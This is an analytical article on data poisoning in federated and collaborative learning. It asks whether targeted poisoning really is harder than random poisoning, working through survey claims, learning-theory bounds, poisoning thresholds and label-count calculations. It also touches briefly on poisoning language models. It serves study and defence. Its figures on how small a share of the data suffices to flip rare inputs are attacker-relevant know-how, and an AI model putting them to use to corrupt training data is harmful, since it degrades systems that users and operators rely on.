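# Why targeted data poisoning is harder than random poisoning in collaborative machine learning

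## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Collaborative machine learning trains one shared model on data from many participants, which may be people, phones, hospitals or companies. Spam filters learn this way from the emails that users mark as junk, and Google trains its Gboard phone keyboard partly on what people type. The shared model gets far more data than any participant holds alone, but strangers can supply some of that data, and some of them may have reasons to supply bad data. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone corrupts training data to make the trained model misbehave.

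Targeted poisoning aims to produce a chosen wrong output on chosen inputs, as when a spammer wants a filter to let through one particular advertisement. Random poisoning aims to lower overall accuracy. A competitor who wants the filter to become useless would use it. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), a paper on a defence against poisoning, states that targeted poisoning is more difficult than random poisoning, especially when each participant supplies only a small part of the data. Later surveys repeat the comparison as a general truth. Testing it requires knowing how the training works and defining "difficult" precisely.

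### How collaborative training works

In the simplest arrangement, the participants send their data to a server, which trains a model on all of it. Shen and colleagues call this direct collaborative learning. Its drawbacks, they say, are that the participants lose control of their data and the server has to do all the computing, which can take weeks.

Federated learning avoids both. The name comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a paper from Google about training on mobile phones. Participants keep their data and send the server only an update, meaning the change to the model that they compute from that data. Training proceeds in rounds:

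1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them trains its copy of the model on its own data for a while.
3. Each sends the result back.
4. The server averages the results into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The average gives more weight to participants with more data. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples out of a total of $n$, and its copy of the model after local training has parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, then the new shared model is

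$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

McMahan and colleagues call this procedure federated averaging. Suppose three hospitals train a model on 1,000 scans, of which hospital A holds 600, B holds 300 and C holds 100. One of the model's parameters starts at 2.00. Local training moves it to 2.10 at A, 2.20 at B and 2.10 at C, so the shared value becomes 0.6 × 2.10 + 0.3 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 2.13. If somebody has corrupted C's scans, and training on them moves C's value to 1.50 instead, the shared value becomes 2.07. The corruption changes C's value by 0.60 and the shared value by 0.06, a tenth as much, because C holds a tenth of the scans.

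In this example, the attacker controls 10% of the data but makes up a third of the participants, so "the attacker's share" is ambiguous unless it is clear which is meant. For a targeted attack, the share that matters may instead be the attacker's share on the target, meaning the fraction of the data about the target that the attacker controls. If 50 of the 1,000 scans show a certain rare tumour and C holds 40 of them, an attacker at C controls 80% of the scans from which the model learns about that tumour.

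How much influence one participant has varies widely between real systems. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two typical settings. In one, between 2 and 100 organisations train a model together, and most of them take part in every round. In the other, the participants are a million to ten billion phones or similar devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and any given device will probably take part only once, if at all. According to the paper, an attacker who controls a single participant may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous impact among organisations.

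### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes training examples or their labels but leaves the training procedure alone. The participant's software computes its update as usual from the corrupted data, so the attack can do harm only through ordinary training. In update poisoning, often called model poisoning, the attacker sends the server an altered update instead. The survey *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, March 2020) treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, because every data poisoning attack on a federated system also ends in a changed update. Hospital C's corrupted scans could move the shared parameter only as far as training on them would carry it, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can put any number in it. Under plain averaging, a single participant compromised in this way can move the shared model arbitrarily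 far, as a larger survey, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, December 2020), notes.

Shen and colleagues supply the usual measures of what an attack achieves. The success rate is the percentage of the targeted inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output. The accuracy drop is the overall accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus that of the poisoned model: if the first gets 90% of test images right and the second 84%, the drop is 6 points. (Their vocabulary can confuse, since they call the input the "source" and the wrong output the "target". Most other authors use "target" for the input.)

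The name "random poisoning" is slightly misleading, because it refers to the attacker's indifference about which inputs go wrong, and the method may be carefully designed. Shen and colleagues took their two categories from Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, who use the word "indiscriminate"; others say "untargeted". One of the indiscriminate attacks that Huang and colleagues designed taught the spam filter SpamBayes to associate an entire dictionary with spam, so that it would block ordinary mail. Assigning labels at random is a cruder way to do random poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists random shuffling of labels as an untargeted method and the deliberate swapping of particular labels as a targeted one. An experiment that compares a carefully built targeted attack with random labels therefore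 varies the attacker's skill as well as the attacker's goal.

A backdoor is a targeted effect that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model labels any green car pictured with that mark as a bird. The trigger can also be a feature the pictures already have. For example, a model might learn to label all green cars as birds, even without a mark.

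The definition of targeted poisoning involves two separate choices, which writers often conflate. An attacker may choose which input the model should get wrong, and may also choose the wrong output it should give. Someone who wants a particular stop sign misread, but does not care as what, has made only the first choice. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of attack "untargeted", meaning that it succeeds if the model gives any incorrect label. Avent and colleagues instead use "untargeted" for an attack on the model's overall accuracy, and warn in a footnote that research on fooling already trained models uses the terms the way the review does.

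How much harder it is to cause a particular wrong output than any wrong output depends on the number of possible outputs. With two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong output, while with ten handwritten digits there are nine. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, say that causing any change and causing one particular change are largely the same in classification, but not in text generation. A language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that writes 100 of them can produce some 10^470 different texts, so changing its original answer is very different from making it write a specific harmful sentence. Most results in the poisoning literature are about classifiers and may not carry over to text generation.

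There is also no sharp line between targeted and random poisoning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described an attack's specificity as a continuous spectrum. Their running example is a system that classifies network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. One attacker wants a particular intrusion classified as normal, while another would accept any intrusion. Both want the same wrong output and differ only in how specific the input must be. Huang and colleagues kept the spectrum in 2011. Avent and colleagues add that the two ends can overlap. Trying to ruin a model for everyone except a small group of users can resemble a targeted attack in that group's favour. And an attacker who targets a feature that happens to occur in every test input has carried out an untargeted attack, perhaps without intending to.

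### Where the claim comes from

At the end of the definitions in their 2016 paper, Shen and colleagues write, "Clearly, performing targeted attacks is more difficult than random attacks." Their reason is that the attacker has to poison the data with a specific goal. They add that targeted attacks are "even harder" in collaborative learning, where each user contributes a small portion of the training data.

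They did not compare targeted attacks with random ones, since every attack in their experiments is targeted. They also did not compare the effect of small contributions with a pooled alternative, since the participants keep their data in all the experiments. The remark serves as motivation in the paper, because earlier poisoning research had dealt with pooled data and it was unclear whether targeted attacks would work as well through updates. In the experiments, targeted attacks had success rates of up to 99% when a tenth of the participants were malicious.

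Shen and colleagues describe several handicaps elsewhere in the paper that also bear on the remark about small contributions. A participant in their setting holds little data, cannot see anyone else's, and influences the model only through an update to which the system adds noise for privacy. Only the first handicap concerns the size of the contribution, and it applies equally to pooled data. It also applies only to participants acting alone. Shen and colleagues allow malicious participants, up to just under half of the total, to collude, and a coalition's influence depends on its combined share.

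The 2011 taxonomy by Huang and colleagues distinguishes targeted from indiscriminate attacks but does not rank them by difficulty. The March 2020 survey by Lyu and colleagues cites that taxonomy for the two categories and adds a ranking: "Generally, targeted attacks is more difficult than random attacks", since the attacker has a specific goal to achieve. This wording replaces the earlier "clearly" with "generally", omits the part about small contributions, and adds no evidence. Later surveys repeat the sentence almost word for word, with "untargeted" in place of "random".

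The surveys' summary tables give little support to the claim that targeted attacks are harder. In the December 2020 survey, Lyu and colleagues rate an attack's complexity by whether it can succeed in one round, whether it can run over several, and whether it requires extra knowledge. Targeted and untargeted attacks get identical entries, as they do under the same headings in Raj and colleagues' table six years later. The columns record only yes or no, so they are too coarse to rule out a difference.

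The March 2020 survey by Lyu and colleagues contradicts itself on the number of participants. They write that data poisoning is less effective "in settings with fewer participants like H2C", their abbreviation for federated learning among consumers. But their table lists a large number of participants for the consumer setting, and they mention thousands or even millions in the text. Only the business setting has a handful. Either "fewer participants" or "H2C" must therefore be a mistake. If they meant the consumer setting, the remark agrees with Shen and colleagues that small contributions hamper an attacker, but if they meant fewer participants, it implies the opposite. The first reading is more plausible and fits the judgement of Avent and colleagues about a lone attacker among phones, though the sentence is too ambiguous to cite as evidence for either.

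In *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) reach the same ranking for a different reason. They call untargeted attacks simpler to perform because a targeted attacker has to prepare poisoned data and train on it in every round, while an untargeted attacker can make up an update without looking at any data. This difference in work is real, but it comes from comparing an attacker who works through data with one who writes updates directly. An untargeted attacker who could corrupt only data would also have to prepare it.

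### What "harder" can mean

An attack can be hard for the attacker in at least five ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

- It may need more knowledge. For the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker need only know what language the victim reads. The targeted attack that Huang and colleagues designed against the same filter aims to block one particular email, and for that the attacker has to guess words the email will contain.
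- It may have more conditions to meet at once. Avent and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that changes the model's behaviour on a minority of examples while good accuracy survives on all the others. Shen and colleagues impose no such requirement and simply measure the damage to the rest. By the stricter definition, a poisoned model that misreads the chosen input and much else besides is a failure.
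- It may need a larger share of the data, or of the participants, to reach a given result.
- It may succeed less reliably. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that researchers usually report an average success rate over randomly selected targets, which hides how much easier some inputs are to poison than others. An attacker who needs one specific input may be stuck with a difficult one. Barreno and colleagues had suggested an early reason for such fragility: everything hangs on how the model classifies one point or a few, so a small shift in the boundary between classes can undo the attack.
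- Its effect may fade sooner. Federated training often continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and honest updates that arrive after the attacker has gone may overwrite what the attacker put in.

The attack on a single email requires more knowledge than the dictionary attack, but it might need fewer poisoned messages because it has only one email to block. Comparing the share of data each attack must poison is also difficult because the two goals have no common unit. One would first have to decide whether misfiling a single email is as much of a success as a 5-point drop in accuracy, or a 20-point one, and that choice can change which attack appears to require a larger share of poisoned data.

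Targeted poisoning could be harder than random poisoning to carry out in all five ways and still be harder for a defender to detect. Successful random poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which a system's operator is likely to measure anyway. A targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues say that such attacks leave no trace at the level of the whole data distribution, and they advise defenders to look for the most vulnerable inputs in advance.

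## Theorems on what a specific goal costs the attacker

Shen and colleagues gave one reason for their ranking, that a targeted attacker has a specific goal. The usual explanation is that training can produce an enormous number of different models, and fewer of them satisfy a demanding attacker than an undemanding one. Whether that makes the demanding attacker's task harder depends on what the undemanding one wants.

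### When fewer outcomes make a goal harder

Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits is tested on 10,000 images. One attacker wants it to misread image 17, while a second wants it to misread any image. Every model that misreads image 17 also satisfies the second attacker, who therefore never needs more poisoned data than the first and may need less. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) makes this exact by defining success in terms of a list of models the attacker would accept. The attack succeeds if poisoned data can produce any model on the list, so adding models to the list never makes the attack harder.

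Random poisoning, though, aims to lower overall accuracy, and an attacker who wants a 20-point drop needs about 2,000 additional mistakes. A model that misreads only image 17 achieves the targeted goal but not the random one, while a model that misreads 2,000 other images and gets image 17 right achieves only the random goal. Neither goal's set of successful models contains the other's, so the argument no longer establishes which goal is harder. Comparing the sizes of the sets doesn't help either, because the difficulty of an attack depends on how hard it is to reach the easiest model in its set.

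Specific goals vary greatly in difficulty, and very narrow ones are hard to achieve. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, point to a line of attacks that can make almost any bad outcome more likely if it already has a reasonable chance of happening by accident. One exact setting of a model's parameters has practically no such chance, but a mistake on one particular input often does. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, cite attacks of this kind that raise the chance of error on a specific input from, say, 1% to 50%.

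### What an attacker can do to overall error

The theorems below apply to pooled data and are mostly about how large a share of it the attacker needs. They use the setting of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule with a small error rate on new examples from the same source. This guarantee must hold for every possible source. The symbol η denotes the attacker's share of the training data.

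Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that if the learner is to reach an error rate of ε, the corrupted share must stay below

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy, that is about 9%. The proof takes two candidate rules that disagree only on rare inputs, and has the attacker supply just enough false examples of those inputs to make the data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess. By the same formula, an attacker with 1% of the data can keep any learner's error from falling below about 1%. When the number of possible rules is finite, an attacker can't do much better than this, because a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data can reach any error rate above 4η, given enough examples.

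Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz gave the attacker more power in 2002. In their "nasty noise" model, the attacker sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to replace, so each replacement removes true evidence and adds false evidence. The limit on error becomes 2η, or 2% when η is 1%. The attacker cannot do much better because replacing 1% of the examples changes any rule's error rate on the training set by at most one percentage point. This can make a worse rule look one point better and the truly best rule look one point worse, so the rule that looks best afterwards is at most two points worse than the truly best one.

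That calculation does not depend on how complicated the rules are. The learner does need more examples when the rules are more complicated, and *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives lower bounds on that number for the model of Kearns and Li. But with plenty of data, the limit on error does not change.

Random labels are far weaker than the carefully chosen corruptions these attackers use. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls independent label flips "benign" noise because they affect all examples in the same way, and Kearns and Li note that for some classes of rules, efficient learners can cope with any flip rate below one half. If an attacker with two labels to choose from relabels 60% of the examples by tossing a coin, only 30% end up wrong, and the true label is still more common on average. In this setting, an attacker using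 random labels would need to control nearly all the examples.

### What changes when the attacker knows the test input

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studied the targeted version of the nasty-noise question. The attacker learns which input the model will face, then replaces up to a share η of the training examples to make the model wrong on that input. The learner does not know the target. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when one true rule fits all the clean data, the attacker succeeds on a share of test inputs of order dη against the best possible learner on the worst possible data source. Here d is the VC dimension of the learner's class of rules.

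The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. Straight lines that divide a plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. When the rules can give a set of inputs every combination of labels, you cannot infer anything about one input's label from the labels of the others.

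With d = 10 and η = 1%, dη is 10%, omitting constants, whereas the limit for an attacker who did not know the target was 2%. Both figures are the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn test input wrong, so an attacker with the same share of the data can gain by having a specific target. This reverses the ranking in the surveys.

A simplified version of the data source that Hanneke and colleagues use in their proof shows why knowing the target helps an attacker. Suppose there are ten inputs with unrelated labels. Nine are rare, each making up 0.5% of the data, and the tenth makes up 95.5%. In 10,000 training examples, each rare input appears about 50 times, and an attacker with η = 1% can change 100 examples. If the learner gives each input its most frequent label in the data, relabelling 26 of a rare input's 50 examples flips the model's answer. An attacker who knows the target can do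 this to any of the nine, so 4.5% of test inputs are exposed. An attacker who doesn't know the target can flip at most three, for an error rate of 1.5%. With 99 such rare inputs and one common one, the exposed share would rise to 49.5%, but the attacker without a target could still cause an error rate of only 1.5%.

The 4.5% measures exposure rather than damage. Each targeted attack relabels 26 examples, spoils one input and lowers overall accuracy by half a point. A random attacker who wanted a 10-point drop in this example would have to flip the common input, which takes almost 4,800 relabelled examples. If half a point were enough, the random attacker would also need 26. The targeted attacker therefore needs either a smaller share of the data or the same share, depending on how much damage counts as success for the random attacker. Flipping the common input takes those 4,800 examples whether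 or not the attacker chose it in advance, so it is a poor target for anybody.

The omitted constants are large, and Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best ones. They prove an upper limit of 42dη, which is 420% when d = 10 and η = 1%, and so no limit at all. Their explicit lower limit, dη/32, is 0.3% in the same case, less than the 2% that an attacker can manage without a target. Knowing the target is certain to help when the rules are flexible and the attacker's share is small. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.01%, a targeted attacker can break at least 0.31% of inputs against every learner, while some learner can hold an attacker without a target to just over 0.02%.

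The upper limit comes from a learner that splits the n training examples into about 7ηn groups, trains a separate rule on each group, and lets the rules vote. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, there are 700 groups, and the attacker's 100 examples can spoil at most 100 of them. But each rule learns from only about 14 examples. When d is 10, that is too few to learn much, which is why the guarantee is empty.

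### The coin argument and noisy labels

The results so far assume that one rule fits all the clean data. In practice, similar inputs can have different labels, as when two doctors disagree about similar scans. The natural measure is then the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best rule in the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses an argument about coins to prove that a targeted attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

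As a first example, a learner sees n tosses of a coin with unknown bias and must predict one more. The attacker knows the result of that extra toss and may alter a share η of the n tosses the learner sees.

1. A good learner has to change its mind somewhere. If the coin lands heads 40% of the time it should nearly always predict tails, and at 60% it should nearly always predict heads.
2. Take η = 1%, so that √η is 10%, and suppose the learner's chance of predicting heads climbs from 10% to 90% between those two biases. It rises by 80 points over twenty one-point steps, so somewhere a one-point change in the bias moves it by at least 4 points.
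3. The attacker sets the coin's bias at such a sensitive spot. If the coming toss is heads, the attacker alters 1% of the data to make heads look rarer, and if it is tails, to make heads look commoner. Either way the learner is wrong more often, by an amount of order √η.
4. Now let there be d coins, each tossed equally often, with a test on one of them. About n/d tosses concern that coin. The attacker may alter ηn tosses and spends them all there, so the attacker's share on the target is ηn ÷ (n/d) = dη. With ten coins and 10,000 tosses, the attacker can alter 100 of the 1,000 tosses that matter, or 10%.
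5. Replacing η by dη in the one-coin result gives √(dη).

Chornomaz and colleagues point out a gap in the last step. The attacker sets all the biases before the tosses begin, and the learner might exploit a pattern among them. If every coin had a bias of 52%, for instance, the learner could pool all 10,000 tosses, and the attacker would again control 1% of the relevant data. They close the gap by having the attacker draw each coin's bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner, so the learner can't learn anything about the coin that matters from the others.

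With d = 10 and η = 1%, √(dη) is about 32%, again with constants omitted. With the constants included, the lower limit is a thirty-sixth of that, 0.9%, and the upper limit again exceeds 100%. An attacker who does not know the target can add about 2 percentage points of excess error, because the calculation for nasty noise also holds when labels are noisy.

Noisy labels also make predictable learners vulnerable. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a targeted attacker can force any deterministic learner, one that always draws the same conclusion from the same data, to at least about twice the error of the best rule. The best possible error in predicting a fair coin is 50%, so twice that means being wrong every time. For example, a learner might see 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predict whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who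 can alter 100 tosses, or 1% of the data, can nearly always change the majority to the wrong side. By the normal approximation, this learner would be wrong about 98% of the time.

The learner can solve this problem by picking 100 of the tosses at random and going by their majority. The sample then contains one altered toss on average, and the margin between heads and tails is usually too wide for one toss to matter. For general classes of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that chooses a rule at random, strongly favouring those with few training errors. They also show how to design a randomised learner so that an attacker gains nothing from seeing its random choices in advance.

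### When the attacker's share shrinks

The bound dη falls to zero along with η. Gao and colleagues had already proved that learning still works under targeted poisoning if the corrupted share vanishes as the data grow, for example if an attacker can change only √m of m examples. One of their methods is to train on a random sample of √(m/b) examples, where b is the number the attacker can change. If 1,000 of a million examples are corrupt, the learner trains on about 31 and has about a 3% chance of picking any corrupt ones. As the data grow, the sample gets bigger and this chance gets smaller, but slowly, and the learner would need a trillion examples to train on 1,000 of them.

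Gao and colleagues found that targeted poisoning can push the error toward 100% if the attacker's share stays constant, however small. In their example, the data points lie on two circles in space, one above the other, and each circle has its own label. The attacker relabels a short arc around the target and the matching arc on the opposite side of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the altered data perfectly but gets the target wrong. The attack works for any target point on either circle.

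That does not contradict the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, even though these rules have a VC dimension of only 3, because the two results concern different learners. Gao and colleagues consider learners whose error on clean data would fall to zero as the data grow. Such a learner must eventually learn any pattern that covers a fixed share of the examples, including one the attacker made. The voting learner is given η in advance and trains each of its rules on a fixed number of examples, so it misses patterns that small, including some true ones.

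If an attacker controls only one participant, the attacker's share shrinks as more participants of similar size join, so the theorem of Gao and colleagues protects against this attack. It gives no protection against an attacker who recruits a constant percentage of participants, even if each recruit contributes very little, because the attacker's total share does not shrink.

### Reaching chosen parameters

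The most specific goal of all is to make training produce one particular model, with every parameter as the attacker wants it. Suya and colleagues derived a minimum number of poisoned examples for this. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. If the attacker's model fits the clean data worse than some rival does, the poisoned examples have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only so much. Leaving out the terms for regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the minimum is

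$$\frac{L(\theta_p) - L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\,l(\theta;x,y) - l(\theta_p;x,y)\,\big]},$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the clean data, $l$ the loss on a single example, $\theta_p$ the attacker's model and $\theta$ any rival. If the attacker's model has a total loss 500 higher than the rival's, and no single example can favour it by more than 2.5, the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned examples.

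The same formula covers targeted and random goals, because the attacker can choose a model that achieves either. Suya and colleagues computed it for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. For the targeted goal, they used census records and chose models that labelled everyone in one low-income group as high-income. For the random goal, they used images of the digits 1 and 7 and of dogs and fish, and chose models with a given overall error.

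| Goal | Clean examples | Minimum poisoned examples | Number the attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel one low-income group (range over three groups) | 15,682 | 1,667–1,863 | 1,866–2,163 |
| 5% overall error, digits | 13,007 | 874 | 1,737 |
| 15% overall error, digits | 13,007 | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| 10% overall error, dogs and fish | 1,800 | 15 | 32 |
| 30% overall error, dogs and fish | 1,800 | 83 | 169 |

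The targeted attacks used poisoned data equal to 12–14% of the clean data, while the random attacks used 13–48% on digits and 2–9% on dogs and fish. These figures don't show that either goal needs less poisoned data, since no data set appears under both goals and the two random cases differ more from each other than the goals do. The minimum applies only to the model that the attack reached. Another model might have done the same harm with less poisoned data, and Suya and colleagues did not search for the one that needed the least.

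Lu and colleagues found a sharper version of the limit. In logistic regression, a standard method of classification, training settles where the pushes of all the examples on the parameters balance out. To hold the model at chosen parameters $w$, the poisoned examples must cancel the push of the clean ones. Measured along the direction of $w$, a poisoned example can push back with a force of at most about 0.28, whatever its content. The number of poisoned examples per clean example must therefore reach the threshold

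$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{0.28},\ 0\right\},$$

where $g(\mu)$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at $w$, and the numerator is the clean data's push along $w$. A push of 0.14 gives τ = 0.5, or one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Below the threshold no poisoned data can produce those parameters, however cleverly the attacker designs them. In least-squares regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes, a single example can push with unlimited force, so there is no threshold and any share above zero will do. And some parameters in logistic regression have a threshold of zero, because the clean data already push in a convenient direction.

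For the harmful models that Lu and colleagues chose, τ ranged from about 1 to 2.5, which means at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Far fewer were enough to do most of the damage. One chosen model, a logistic regression on handwritten digits, had an accuracy 71 points below normal and a threshold of 1.15 poisoned examples per clean one. Adding 0.1 per clean example lowered accuracy by 64 points when the poisoned images could have impossible pixel values, and by 27 points when they were confined to the normal range. The same pattern held for neural networks, where the threshold is only a necessary condition.

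The argument from fewer outcomes holds here, since an attacker who insists on exact parameters needs about ten times as much poisoned data as one who accepts any model that is nearly as bad. But this has little bearing on ordinary targeted poisoning, because an attacker who wants one stop sign misread can accept any of the many models that misread it, whatever their other parameters.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

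In nearly all of these results, both targeted and random attackers know the clean training data and the learning method, and targeted attackers also know their target. For example, the random attacker in Kearns and Li's model knows the true rule and the distribution of the data, and has unlimited computing power. The theorems therefore compare how much poisoned data each goal requires when the attacker has this knowledge. A participant in federated learning cannot see other participants' data, which may hurt a targeted attacker more than a random one, as it did in the attacks on SpamBayes.

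The bounds dη and √(dη) also describe the worst data source for the learner. Real data may be less vulnerable, especially where an input's label can be checked against those of similar inputs, which is impossible by design with the coins. But a source need not be contrived to be vulnerable. Gao and colleagues found that, for linear rules on points spread evenly over a sphere, the share of corrupted data a targeted attacker needs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For points with 10,000 coordinates, that share is on the order of 1%, ignoring constants.

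The theorems on targeted inputs require only that the model get the target wrong, whatever it does on other inputs. In the examples with rare inputs and coins, though, the attacker tampers only with data about the target. The bounds dη and √(dη) are for problems with two labels, so they do not measure how much harder it is to force a particular wrong answer when several are possible.

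## Calculations and theorems on a small share of the data

Shen and colleagues also wrote that targeted attacks are even harder when each participant supplies only a small portion of the data. Dilution is the simplest reason to believe this, but it cannot by itself make targeted poisoning harder than random poisoning. If hospital C had held a thousandth of the scans instead of a tenth, the same corruption would have moved the shared parameter by 0.0006 instead of 0.06, and averaging would have shrunk a random attacker's update by the same factor.

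### How far averaging protects a model

Federated learning dilutes an attacker's data no more than pooling does. Each step of training on pooled data updates the model by the average of the changes each example would produce alone. If every participant in a federated system takes one such step on its own data, the average of their updates, weighted by number of examples, is exactly the same. An attacker with 10% of the examples therefore has the same influence whether one participant holds them or a hundred do. This equivalence is only approximate when participants take several steps between averages, as they usually do. If each participant contributes little data, though, the attacker has to recruit or impersonate more of them to reach 10%.

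Dilution also slows an attack more reliably than it stops one. Suppose that in each round, every participant's training moves a parameter a tenth of the way toward the value that best fits its own data. The attacker has 10% of the data and wants a value of 1.00, while 2.00 best fits the honest data. The parameter settles at 1.90, however long training lasts. Now suppose the honest data do not affect this parameter. Each round then closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1.00, so the parameter has gone 63% of the way after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. An attacker with 1% of the data would need about ten times as many rounds to get as far.

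### Counting labels

Shen and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits provides numbers for a rough calculation. They divided 60,000 images among 30 participants, 2,000 each. Each malicious participant replaced its data with 2,000 copies of its images of one digit, all with the same wrong label. For simplicity, assume that the ten digits are equally common, so that an honest participant has 200 images of each, and that the trained model gives each digit its most common label in the combined data.

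| Malicious participants | Share of all data | Wrong labels on the targeted digit | Right labels on it | Share on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 2,000 | 5,800 | 26% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 4,000 | 5,600 | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 6,000 | 5,400 | 53% |

By a count of labels, three malicious participants out of 30 are enough for the attack to succeed, because nine-tenths of the honest images show other digits and do not count against them. Real networks do not count labels this way. With three malicious participants, Shen and colleagues measured a success rate of 94% for one pair of digits and 3% for another, although the count predicts success for both.

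The same reasoning gives a threshold for any number of classes. Let $f$ be the attacker's share of all the data and $C$ the number of equally common classes. An attacker who puts everything into one class, under one wrong label, needs $f$ to exceed the honest data on that class:

$$f > \frac{1-f}{C}, \quad\text{or}\quad f > \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

Now suppose the attacker wants every class misread and gives each class its own consistent wrong label. The attacker's data then spread over all the classes just as the honest data do, so the wrong labels win only if $f$ is above 1/2. If the attacker instead picks a wrong label at random for each example, the wrong labels in a class also split $C-1$ ways and compete with one another. Any one of them overtakes the right label only when

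$$\frac{f}{C-1} > 1-f, \quad\text{or}\quad f > \frac{C-1}{C}.$$

| Classes | One class, one wrong label | Every class, consistent wrong labels | Every class, random wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derived the thresholds for mislabelling every class. These thresholds apply to an ideal classifier, which knows how probable each label is for each input and chooses the most probable. If the wrong labels for a class are spread evenly over $s$ alternatives, the threshold is $s/(s+1)$, or 1/2 for one alternative and $(C-1)/C$ for all $C-1$. They also trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. Accuracy stayed high until the share of wrong labels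 approached the predicted threshold, then fell steeply.

These thresholds assume that every label the attacker supplies is wrong. If the attacker instead draws labels at random from all the classes, some will be right by accident. As with labels chosen by coin toss, the attack then fails unless the attacker controls nearly all the data.

The gap between 9.1% and 90% is weaker evidence against the surveys' ranking than it seems, because the three attacks do different amounts of damage. Flipping one of ten classes lowers accuracy by 10 points, while the other two attacks leave a model that gets everything wrong. A random attacker who wants only a 10-point drop can also concentrate on one class, and then needs the same 9.1%. In general, spoiling $j$ classes out of $C$ takes a share of the data above $j/(C+j)$. With ten classes, the thresholds are 16.7% for a 20-point drop, 33.3% for a 50-point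 drop and 50% for total failure. By this count, the required share depends on how much of the honest data the attacker has to outnumber. Choosing the victim class in advance doesn't change that share when all the classes are equally common.

The formula also implies that targeted attacks get easier as the number of classes grows. Shen and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiments, in which attacks on ten digits succeeded more often than attacks on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The two experiments also used different images and networks, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the number of classes, but they show that the thresholds poorly predict how a real network will behave.

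### Rare inputs

A target can be much narrower than a whole class. If a fraction $q$ of the honest data concerns the target and the attacker puts all its data there, the malicious labels outnumber the honest ones once $f$ exceeds $q/(1+q)$. For inputs that make up 1% of the honest data, this threshold is slightly under 1% of all the data. A single malicious participant among the 30 holds 3.3% of the data, which is too little to flip a whole digit but enough to outnumber the honest labels on any kind of image making up less than about 3.4% of the honest data. The ten-coin argument for targeted poisoning of pooled data also relies on the attacker concentrating its data on a small target.

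If a million participants contribute equal shares of the data, one attacker can outnumber the honest data only on inputs rarer than one in a million. Common inputs are therefore almost completely protected, but a village name or an unusual surname typed on a phone keyboard could well be that rare.

The calculation assumes that no other data affects how the network classifies the target, which is seldom true. Suppose the target is a seven with a bar through its stem, and such sevens make up 1% of the images. Ordinary sevens make up another 9%, and because the two kinds look alike, what the network learns from ordinary sevens partly determines how it classifies barred ones. The attacker then has to outweigh between 1% and 10% of the honest data, depending on how sharply the network separates the two kinds. Common inputs give no such protection to a rare input that resembles nothing else.

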